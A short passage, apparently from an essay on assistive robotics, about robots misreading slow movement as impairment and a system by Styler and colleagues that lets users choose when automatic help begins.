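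A robot that attributes all slow movement to impairment would misread people like him, treating their preference for doing the task themselves as a constraint to remove. This is the opposite of the two-cup mistake. The preference can also depend on how the person feels that day. One of Styler and colleagues' participants said that the automatic mode was important on days when he wasn't feeling his best. Their system lets the user decide when to start each automatic movement, so he can ask for more help on those days without the robot having to infer whether he is tired or has changed his mind about wanting control.
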